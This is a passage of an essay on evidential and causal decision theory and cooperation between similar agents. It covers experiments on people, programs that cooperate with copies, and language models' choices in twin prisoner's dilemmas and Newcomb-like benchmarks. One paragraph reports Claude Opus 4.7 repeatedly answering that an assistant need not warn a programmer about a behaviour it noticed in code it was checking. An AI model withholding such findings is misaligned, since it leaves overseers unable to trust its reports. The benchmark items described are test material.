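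Binmore's objection still has force against anyone who tries to derive cooperation from symmetry alone. The comparison relies on EDT or something like it, so a causalist can accept the symmetry and reject the comparison. Jeffrey makes a related criticism of Hofstadter, whose argument assumes that the probability of the other player giving a certain answer, given that I give it, stays fixed while I deliberate. Jeffrey instead holds fixed the probability of each player's answer given the hidden characteristic they share, so my answer tells me less about the other player's as I discover that characteristic. He concludes that a prisoner in this position is ignorant of what is already moving her rather than truly undecided about what to do. That seems too strong when the shared characteristic is a way of reasoning, because she decides by using it.

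### Information about the other player

Anna's choice also tells her less when she learns about Ben's choice directly. Suppose her credence that Ben matches her is 0.95 whichever option she takes, so that Δ is 0.9. A guard then tells her what Ben has chosen, and the guard's accuracy doesn't depend on what she does. By Bayes's rule, her remaining Δ is the same whichever choice the guard reports:

| Accuracy of the guard's report | Δ after hearing it |
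|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 |

The stakes determine whether the remaining link is enough to justify cooperating. In Lewis's game, Δ only has to exceed 0.001, so Anna should stay silent even after a report that is 99.9 percent reliable. If the benefit were only ten times the cost, Δ would have to exceed 0.1, and the same report would lead her to defect. This is how the postal worker's accurate predictions ruined cooperation among Hofstadter's players, and opinion polls may similarly weaken the evidence that a voter's own choice provides.

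An evidentialist may therefore seem to have a reason to stay ignorant, as in Newcomb's problem. If a perfectly reliable guard speaks to both twins, each informs and leaves with $1,000, whereas each can expect about $950,000 if neither listens. Anna would pay a lot not to hear the report, and her declining it is a sign that Ben declines it too. Lewis complained that this reasoning treats acting like an ostrich as rational. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, by Isaacs and Levinstein, tries to support his complaint with a new case.

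The comparison with an ostrich is a little unfair to Anna, because she expects the news to make both twins behave worse and isn't hiding from bad news about something already settled between them. If she can bind herself before the guard arrives to stay silent, the report can do no harm and she has no reason to refuse it. Oesterheld describes a case in which the harmful information is how a coin landed. A reliable predictor tosses the coin and, if it lands tails, asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she has seen tails, paying only loses her $100, so an evidentialist who hasn't committed will keep her money, and she would have done better never to look at the coin.

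### When an evidentialist wants to know

Only some information about another agent weakens the link. Anna might learn what Ben has chosen, or she might learn how similar they are. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when an evidentialist would seek evidence about similarity, assuming for simplicity that nobody observes or predicts what anyone else does.

In the simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so paying is worthwhile if Δ exceeds one third. For a small fee, each can press a button that reveals whether their Δ is 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that it is 0.5. If they pay without checking, each expects to gain 0.8 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) + 0.2 × (0.1 × $3 − $1) = $0.26. If they check and pay only when Δ is high, each expects to gain $0.40 minus the fee. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the fee is below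 14 cents.

Pressing the button does no harm because it leaves the expected link unchanged. Alice's Δ is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 before she presses it, and its expected value afterwards is the same. But the guard's report lowers Δ whatever its content. Finnveden proves that if nobody observes or predicts anybody else, evidence preserves the expected link unless it is the agent's own choice or an effect of that choice. Updating on Alice's own choice would always reduce the link to zero, since a settled choice no longer depends on anything.

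The results are stranger when the links run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, each with a Δ of 0.5 and with no links in the other direction. This could happen if each has already learned something about one neighbour's move. Each can again pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, because that only suggests that Bob sends money to Carol. She should send it to Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers, because that suggests that Bob sends money to Alice. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

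Now suppose that each of these links is either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and that checking one costs 10 cents. If Alice checks her own link with Bob and pays only if it exists, she saves money half the time. But Bob is then likely to follow the same policy and check his link with Carol, so he sends Alice money less often, and her expected gain falls to $0.15. If she instead checks whether Carol's choice is linked to hers, Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice's is linked to his, so he pays exactly when her choice makes a difference. Her expected gain then rises to $0.90. Finnveden calls it "quite wild" that, under these assumptions, an evidentialist should investigate whose choices are linked to hers and needn't care whose choices hers is linked to.

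An evidentialist can lose her reason to cooperate by learning about her own position, even if she learns nothing about anyone's choice. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50 percent chance of becoming powerful, and each would do well if whichever of them gained power helped the other. While neither knows who it will be, Alice's willingness to help is evidence that Bob would help her. Once she learns that she is the powerful one, she has no selfish reason to help, because Bob can do nothing for her. Finnveden argues that if Alice could choose how her later self will act, she would want it to help the agents who were linked to her original decision, regardless of which agents it is linked to by then. If she can't make that choice in advance, she has a reason to put off finding out who gained power.

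## Do people and computer programs cooperate more with partners like themselves?

People and language models both tend to cooperate more with partners who seem similar to them, but in people it is hard to show that evidential reasoning is the cause. A player may also cooperate because she likes her partner, wants to be fair, or hasn't thought the game through. Experimenters can separate these motives by telling her what her partner has done. Evidential reasoning then gives her no reason to cooperate, whereas fairness still does if her partner has cooperated.

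### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with *Scientific American* paying the winnings. Each player sent in one choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted as their move against everybody. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, they would get $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected. The invitation told them to make as much money for themselves as they could and to consult nobody.

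Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15.

Hofstadter had expected most of the participants to cooperate because they saw that they were all in the same position. The cooperators whose reasons he quotes had other motives. Dan Dennett said he would feel better about gaining a small sum by cooperating than a larger one by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Their choices are therefore poor evidence that people reason superrationally.

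One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came closer. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. Although he had used his own inclinations to predict the other players' choices, he then treated those choices as fixed, calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected.

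The players could have accepted evidential reasoning and still defected, because with these payoffs it favors cooperating only if a player's choice is strongly correlated with the others' choices. If a player expects 30 percent of the others to cooperate when she defects, she must expect more than 73 percent to cooperate when she does for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. Few people would expect so large a difference from nineteen strangers. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph telling the players that they were all rational and were all being told so.

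Similarity can also make cooperation harder. Bob Wolf, a logician who had argued for defecting, invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is the better bet only if each of the other nineteen has less than about an 11 percent chance of pressing. A player who has a slight doubt may infer that the others have it too, which gives her reason to doubt more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". Wolf said he would press the button even if all the other players were logicians.

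### Acting for the sake of a good sign

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold circulating water before and after exercise. The experimenters led some of them to believe that people who can bear the cold longer after exercise tend to live longer, and led the rest to believe the opposite. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed was a sign of a long life, though most denied having tried to change it.

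This resembles quitting in the smoking lesion case, since leaving an arm in cold water doesn't lengthen anyone's life. But a student who realised that she was holding out to get a good sign would have to discount that sign, as the tickle defence predicts. The effect therefore seems to depend on people not noticing their own motive. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, treat such behaviour as sending a signal to oneself. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people deliberately change what they do and then treat the result as something they merely observed. They hypothesised that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view, and tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

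Anna's reasoning about her twin doesn't need such self-deception, because she can openly admit why she stays silent. The cold-water study shows that people act for the sake of good news, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would cooperate for Anna's reason.

The second experiment is closer to her case. Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election and gave them one of two theories. In one, the result depends on how many of each party's committed supporters turn out, and in the other, it depends on voters who belong to neither party. A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, but under the first, a supporter can treat her own decision to vote as a sign that others like her are voting. Students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote.

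Evidential reasoning explains this result well, but a student might also feel a stronger duty to vote after reading that people like her decide elections. The election was also imaginary, so students could say they would vote without having to do it.

### What players do once they know the other's move

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a more direct test in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton undergraduates played a series of computer games for money, each against a different unseen opponent. The series included prisoner's dilemmas that appeared three times in disguise, once with the opponent's choice hidden, once with the player told that the opponent had defected, and once with the player told that the opponent had cooperated.

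| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

In about a quarter of these sets of three, a student defected both when she knew her opponent had defected and when she knew her opponent had cooperated, but cooperated when she didn't know her opponent's choice. Fairness can't easily explain this. Someone who wants to repay cooperation has the most reason to cooperate when she knows her opponent has cooperated, yet the students cooperated less than half as often in that case as when they didn't know.

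A self-interested evidentialist would behave just as these students did. In one of the games, the payoffs were 85, 75, 30 and 25 points, so she should cooperate if she is more than 57 percent confident that her opponent's choice will match hers. Once she knows what her opponent has done, she should defect. In the same study, 65 percent of the students given a version of Newcomb's problem took only one box.

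Shafir and Tversky had a different explanation, which was that people often fail to work through the possibilities when they don't know which one is true. In related work, many students said they would buy a holiday if they knew they had passed an exam or if they knew they had failed, but preferred to wait if they didn't yet know. Buying a holiday isn't evidence about an exam result, so evidential reasoning can't explain that pattern. Shafir and Tversky also suggested that some players act as though their choice could influence the opponent's, without really believing it, and called this "quasi-magical thinking".

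To separate evidential reasoning from a general difficulty with uncertainty, an experimenter has to hide the opponent's choice and vary how similar the opponent is to the player. In *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005), Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger argued that players cooperate because they expect others to choose as they do. Ilan Fischer found support for his similarity threshold in two experiments, published in 2009 as *Friend or Foe*.

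This rules out the idea that uncertainty alone produces cooperation, but affection could produce the same pattern. If a player values her partner's money at a fraction *w* of her own, she helps when *w* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the partner and *c* is her cost. An evidentialist helps under the same condition, with Δ in place of *w*. If people like those who resemble them, they will help similar partners more, and most readily when helping costs little. The two explanations predict different behavior once the player knows her partner's move, because affection still gives her the same reason to help and evidential reasoning does not. An experiment to distinguish them would therefore have to vary both the partner's similarity and whether the player knows the move.

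### Do people's own choices predict other people's?

Evidential reasoning also depends on the factual premise that a person's choice is evidence of what others choose. People do treat their own choices this way. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 percent of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33 percent would. Ross called this the false consensus effect. In a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests, Brian Mullen and colleagues found the effect highly reliable and moderate in size.

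The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that some of the false consensus effect is sound reasoning, despite its name. A person who knows nothing else about a group can treat herself as a sample of one. Suppose she first thinks that any proportion of cooperators, from none to all, is equally likely. By Bayes's rule, she should expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if she cooperates, and one third if she defects. Her Δ with each of them is therefore one third.

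That link would be more than enough to favor cooperating in Lewis's game, but not in Hofstadter's, where a player with these beliefs would expect $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting. The link also weakens quickly as she learns how other people chose. If she has seen the choices of 100 earlier players, 30 of whom cooperated, her own choice changes her estimate of the chance that another player cooperates by only about one percentage point. This supports Oesterheld's doubt that such reasoning often matters between people on Earth, unless the stakes are very lopsided or the partner resembles her much more than an ordinary group member does.

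The effect also doesn't show why people choose as they do. Someone may cooperate because she already expects others to, or she may choose first and then raise her estimate of how many others cooperate to justify her choice. Buresh's case shows that a person can believe others are like him and still not see this as a reason to cooperate.

### Programs that read each other's code

With computer programs, the designers can build in the dependence and specify what information each program has. Suppose Anna and Ben each write a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One cooperative program follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both submit this program, both cooperate. If Anna instead submits one that defects, Ben's program detects the difference and defects too. Neither player can gain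 by switching programs while the other does not, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Several game theorists proposed the rule independently, beginning in the 1980s.

A causalist can accept this reasoning because Ben's program reads Anna's, so her choice of program causes his to act as it does. The people who write the programs don't face the harder question of whether a program that is already running should cooperate with its copy.

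The rule is fragile, since a single extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues proposed a more flexible program, which cooperates if its own cooperation implies the other's. But programs can rarely read each other's full code. Doing so is also awkward for neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, because at least one network would have to take in another as large as itself.

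### Programs that see only how alike they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) replaces the code with a single number measuring how differently the two programs handle the decision. In a simple version, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gets 1 for herself. Each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the observed difference is at or below it. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

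If both players choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate. If Anna lowers hers to 0.9, the thresholds differ by 0.1. Her program then cooperates only when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 20 percent of the time, and she gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Ben's program now defects 10 percent of the time, so she loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. She loses more than she gains, so she has no reason to lower her threshold. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a pair of programs that always defect.

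According to the main theorem, an outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself if the other tried to minimize her payoff. A similarity score, even one with only two values, therefore makes possible all the cooperation that reading the full code does. The proof uses a measure that reports a match only when both players have submitted the intended programs. Each program plays its part in the outcome if the measure reports a match and punishes the other player if it doesn't.

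A measure of similarity between programs need not match the ordinary sense of likeness. Some measures allow an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. A second theorem rules out such lopsided results if the measure meets three conditions: it treats the players symmetrically, it never rates any program as more similar to a given program than that program's exact copy, and a large difference gives little information about the other program. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff.

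The theorems don't show that programs would learn to cooperate, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also reports experiments with neural networks. Each network had to learn complicated functions for cooperating and defecting, and could cooperate partially. Full cooperation by both gave each a payoff of −1, and full defection by both gave each −5. The networks took turns adjusting, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting against each other, with an average payoff of about −5.26.

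In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against random networks, and so learned to cooperate when the observed difference was small and defect when it was large. When two of these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all runs was about −2.77. The preparation mattered because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar partners unless its partner already does the same, so neither network would benefit from starting first. Even the prepared networks unlearned some of their cooperation.

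### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Two copies of one model given the same prompt are closer to exact twins than any two people are. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how such models reason about these cases. The set now has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, which tracks results on it. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 are about the model's own view. In the 2024 study, models that did better on the first kind of question tended to give answers that agreed more with EDT on the second.

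Later models continue this trend. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* cites a June 2025 test in which every model took one box in Newcomb's problem. It reports that the major models of early 2026 also took one box, but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion case. This combination fits FDT, and also fits EDT if the tickle defence succeeds.

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that agreement with EDT also rises when a model spends more computation on a question. But when Mythos 5 worked at full effort, it often considered FDT by name. In 90 of the 102 answers where it worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always followed their recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. The original questions compare only EDT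 and CDT, so they may have counted support for FDT as support for EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 trials when asked directly to choose a theory.

Some of the attitude questions also measure something else. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a question in which an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will learn to act more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts towards CDT, though someone could answer "no" without accepting CDT.

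The models have probably also learned much of the philosophical literature. In one answer that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 recognised a version of the termite letter, named the paper it came from and gave that paper's verdict as the "expected answer". Such answers may reflect a model's training data more than how it would act when something is at stake.

### Language models that know how similar their partner is

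Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, looked at choices in games instead. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma along with a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent for the two players, and collected ten choices from each model at each score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The score affected them very differently:

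| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70 percent at a score of 80, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

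Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for motives they would have to infer in people. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check each text for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the texts. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as a causalist would, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces an answer, but here it fits the choices and counts against fairness as the explanation.

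Many of the cooperating models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. They usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. This makes cooperating look better than it should, because it implies that the other player always defects against a defector. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating would then have the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a match was above 1/3, instead of 5/7.

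A model might also cooperate because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this possibility in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, as part of a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself. Cooperation depended on the expected correlation, not the partner's identity. As far as I know, no experiment on people has separated the effects of correlation and identity as clearly.

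Repeated games are weaker evidence of acausal reasoning, because even a causalist may cooperate to influence its partner's later moves. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the partner's choice, so Kundu and colleagues told the models where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like questions, and others were sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when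 the score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

People seem to make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Jerry Burger and colleagues in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday. But a shared birthday may simply make the stranger more likeable.

Kundu and colleagues also had the models play with similarity scores based on their actual answers to several sets of questions. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions were high, and the models gained about 72 percent of the extra payoff that full cooperation would have brought over mutual defection. Scores based on a very hard academic exam were low, and the models almost always defected. When the models instead rated their own similarity to another model after reading its answers and explanations,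 they gave high ratings even on the exam, where their answers often differed, and cooperated much more. Such high ratings can produce cooperation, but they don't show that the two models would choose alike.

### How training can change a model's choice

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes the effects of training the model Kimi K2.6 this way on twin prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts stated that the other player was a copy of Kimi reading the same text. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so each gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected.

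For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. Training reinforced answers graded above the group's average and weakened those below it. In any mixed group, a defecting answer scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperating one, because it avoids the 1-point loss from cooperating and has one more cooperator among its 15 partners. Training therefore favoured defection, although a group of 16 cooperating answers would have scored higher than a group of 16 defecting ones.

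This grading compares different choices against nearly the same partners, as a causalist would. It resembles Okasha and Martens's experiment, which changes one organism but not its partner. An evidentialist would instead compare groups that all cooperate with groups that all defect, but subtracting the group's average removes that difference.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions, making it 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Developers are unlikely to train their models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the effect may be much weaker in more realistic settings.

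The new attitude also depended on how the experimenters worded the question. When they asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model's answer was yes in 0 of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, the answer was never yes, before or after training.

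## When does correlation change what an impartial altruist should do?

In the experiments on similar partners, liking a partner and being correlated with that partner are treated as rival explanations of cooperation. An altruist who thinks like-minded people decide as she does has both reasons to cooperate. Correlation can matter a great deal to someone who cares a little about others, but it often doesn't change the choice of someone who values everyone's good equally.

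### Caring about the other player

In the helping game, Anna can pay a cost *c* to give Ben a benefit *b*, and Ben can do the same for her. Suppose she gives his payoff a weight *a*, which is 0 if she is selfish and 1 if she values his good as much as her own. If she helps, she loses *c* and Ben gains a benefit that she values at *ab*. If Ben helps, she gains *b* and he bears a cost that she values at *ac*. Her helping raises her credence that Ben helps by Δ, so EDT favours helping when

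(*ab* − *c*) + Δ(*b* − *ac*) > 0.

A causalist counts only the first bracket. When *a* is 0, the condition reduces to the familiar Δ*b* > *c*.

Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 2. If Anna gives Ben's payoff half the weight of her own, the first bracket is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the second is 3 − 1 = 2, so she should help if Δ is above 0.25. She would keep her money if Δ were zero. If she gave Ben's payoff no weight, Δ would have to be above two thirds for her to help.

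| Weight *a* on Ben's payoff | Δ needed when *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.67 or more | No positive link needed |

The condition is equivalent to (*a* + Δ)*b* > (1 + *a*Δ)*c*. Swapping *a* and Δ leaves it unchanged, so a weight of 0.5 with a link of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 0.25 with a link of 0.5. A selfish player facing an exact copy and an impartial altruist facing a complete stranger both help whenever *b* is larger than *c*.

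Suppose two strangers who will never meet again can each accept a 1 percent risk of death to spare the other a 2 percent risk. Either kindness (*a*) or correlation (Δ) is enough by itself to justify accepting the risk if it exceeds 0.5. If both are 0.3, they justify it only in combination. Adding *a* to Δ and comparing the sum with *c*/*b* gives nearly the right answer when both are small, but slightly overstates the case for helping because it ignores the cost to the stranger of helping in return.

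Reciprocity is another possible reason to cooperate. The stranger may try to predict what Anna will do and cooperate only if he expects her to cooperate. An evidentialist can include this in Δ, but it depends on whether he predicts her accurately and acts on the prediction. He could do both without thinking like Anna, and similarity doesn't guarantee either. People are seldom good enough at predicting strangers for reciprocity to give Anna much reason to cooperate.

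### The same choice with larger stakes

For an impartial altruist, *a* is 1 and the condition becomes

(*b* − *c*)(1 + Δ) > 0.

As long as Δ is above −1, the second factor is positive, so whether she should help depends only on the first. She should help if the benefit is larger than the cost, just as under CDT. If the benefit is 3, the cost is 2, and Δ is 0.5, helping is worth 1 under CDT and 1.5 under EDT. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3, those values become −1 and −1.5.

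The same holds with many other people, unless enough of them tend to do the opposite of what she does. If 1,000 others face the same choice and her Δ with each is 0.05, she expects 50 more of them to help if she helps than if she doesn't. Helping is then worth 51 times as much under EDT as under CDT, but it is the right choice under both. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in stakes to argue about what an altruist should do when she is unsure which theory is correct.

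Correlation may, however, change what an only slightly altruistic person should do. Suppose many separate pairs play the game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, and Anna gives everyone else's payoff a weight of 0.1. Helping her own partner is worth 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 to her. Each additional person who helps elsewhere does a net good of 1, which she values at 0.1. She should therefore help if doing so is evidence of more than 17 additional helpers, even if none of them helps her. With enough linked pairs, she reaches the same verdict as an impartial altruist.

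This result depends on her caring equally about the people who help and the people they benefit, as an impartial altruist does. If she gave the helpers a weight of 0.3 because they resemble her and the recipients a weight of 0.1, each additional helper would be worth 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 to her, so the correlation would count against helping.

### Options that are evidence about different things

When Anna and the others all face the same two options, a single Δ applies to the whole choice. With more options, some may be better evidence than others about what other people do, and correlation can then change how an altruist ranks the options.

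Suppose a donor can give $1,000 to a well-tested charity, where it does 10 units of good, or to a local project a friend told her about, where it does 12. She can also keep the money. A hundred other people are deciding whether to give $1,000 to the tested charity, and none of them has heard of the project. If she gives to the charity, each of them is 5 percentage points more likely to give than if she keeps her money, because the published evidence that persuaded her may persuade them. If she gives to the project, each is only 2 points more likely to give, because her gift shows only that people like her are generous.

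The project is better under CDT, by 12 units to 10. Under EDT, giving to the charity is worth 10 + 5 × 10 = 60 units and giving to the project is worth 12 + 2 × 10 = 32, so she should choose the charity.

But a choice is evidence only about people with similar reasons. If she prefers the project on its merits and picks the charity only because that choice is better news, her choice is mainly evidence about other evidentialists, and there may be few of them among the hundred. If the 5 points fell to 1, giving to the charity would be worth only 20 units, and the project would again be the better choice. An altruist should therefore be wary of choosing an option just because it seems most strongly linked to other people's choices.

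### Charities with falling returns

The people most like an altruist often share her aims. Oesterheld observes that there is no need to cooperate with near-copies who already want the same things, although coordinating with them may still be useful. Donors face this coordination problem when a charity can use only a limited amount of money well.

Suppose 2,000 like-minded donors have $1,000 each. Charity A does 10 units of good per dollar with the first $1 million it receives and 4 units per dollar after that. Charity B always does 8.

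| What every donor does | Total good |
|---|---|
| Gives $1,000 to A | 14 million units |
| Gives $1,000 to B | 16 million units |
| Gives $500 to each | 18 million units |

The usual advice to a small donor is to give everything to the charity that will do the most good with her next dollar, because her gift is too small to change which charity that is. If A has received nothing so far, following this advice means giving everything to A. But if all 2,000 donors follow it without knowing what the others are doing, they get the worst result in the table. An evidentialist who is confident that the others will do as she does compares the three rows and splits her money.

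Neyman proposes a similar rule for splitting donations, in a dialogue between two effective altruists. Under this rule, a donor should divide her gift in the proportions that would be best if all like-minded donors used them. In Neyman's example, 1,000 donors have $1,000 each, and the best use of the total is $700,000 for one charity and $300,000 for another, so each donor should give $700 to the first and $300 to the second.

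A causalist can also get this right if she has accurate beliefs about the other donors. Suppose the other 1,999 split their money evenly between A and B, so that A receives $999,500 from them. Her first $500 to A then does 10 units of good per dollar, but any more would do only 4. She should give $500 to A and the rest to B, as the evidentialist does.

The causalist goes wrong if her beliefs about the others are mistaken. Suppose each donor thinks it equally likely that all the others will choose A and that all of them will choose B. A dollar to A is then worth an expected 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 units, and a dollar to B is worth 8, so they all choose B and do 16 million units of good. A causalist who realised that the others reason as she does couldn't settle on this plan, because if she expected them all to choose B, she would do better by giving to A. If they all think alike and predict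 one another correctly, they can settle only on splitting the money evenly.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a result about games in which all players get the same payoff, as impartial altruists do if they agree about what is good. If all the players follow the best policy they could share, no player can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

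The proof starts from the assumption that one player could do better by switching to some other act. All the players could then become slightly more likely to perform that act. If the change in probability is small enough, the chance that two or more players switch is negligible compared with the chance that exactly one does. Since a single switch is an improvement, the small shared change is an improvement too. The original policy therefore can't have been the best one they could share.

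This explains why the two theories agree so often for altruists. If a causalist correctly expects everyone else to follow the best shared policy, she has no reason to deviate from it. Kundu and colleagues prove a related result for two players with the same payoff. The best shared policy remains stable whatever probability each player assigns to the other copying a change of plan.

### When altruists are stuck with a worse plan

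A group of altruists may also settle on a plan that no single member can improve, even though a better plan exists. Correlation can then give an evidentialist a reason to change that a causalist lacks.

In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, and each then gets 5. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. Kundu and colleagues show that selfish players may both keep hunting hares if the chance that one would copy the other's change of plan is at most 3/5. Above 3/5, the only stable outcome is that both hunt the stag.

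Impartial altruists care about the total catch, which is 10 if both hunt the stag, 6 if both hunt hares, and 3 if they choose differently. Suppose Anna is certain that Ben will hunt a hare. Under CDT, she should hunt a hare too, because hunting the stag would reduce the total from 6 to 3. Now suppose she is certain that he will hunt a hare if she does, but thinks he will hunt the stag with probability Δ if she hunts the stag. The expected total from hunting the stag is then 10Δ + 3(1 − Δ), which is more than 6 when Δ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. She therefore still needs some correlation between their choices to justify hunting the stag, though less than if she cared only about her own catch.

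In this example, the causalist doesn't hunt the stag largely because she doubts that Ben will. If she thought there was more than a 30 percent chance that he would hunt it whatever she did, she would hunt it too. If the hunters can talk beforehand, they can agree to hunt it.

Emmons and colleagues give an example in which communication is better than any shared policy. Two identical driverless taxis serve one group that wants to go home and another that wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If they can't communicate and must follow the same policy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing only its own policy, but a single message would let them get 2.

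### Risk

Correlation might also affect how much risk an altruist should accept. Wilkinson considers a choice between certainly saving one person from drowning and spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people. The gamble saves about 1.03 people on average. Many people would still save the one person, because the gamble will probably save nobody.

Decision theorists can represent this caution in several ways, such as by letting each additional life add less utility than the one before. If the utility of saving *v* lives is √*v*, the expected utility is 1 for the certain rescue and (√38)/37, or about 0.17, for the gamble.

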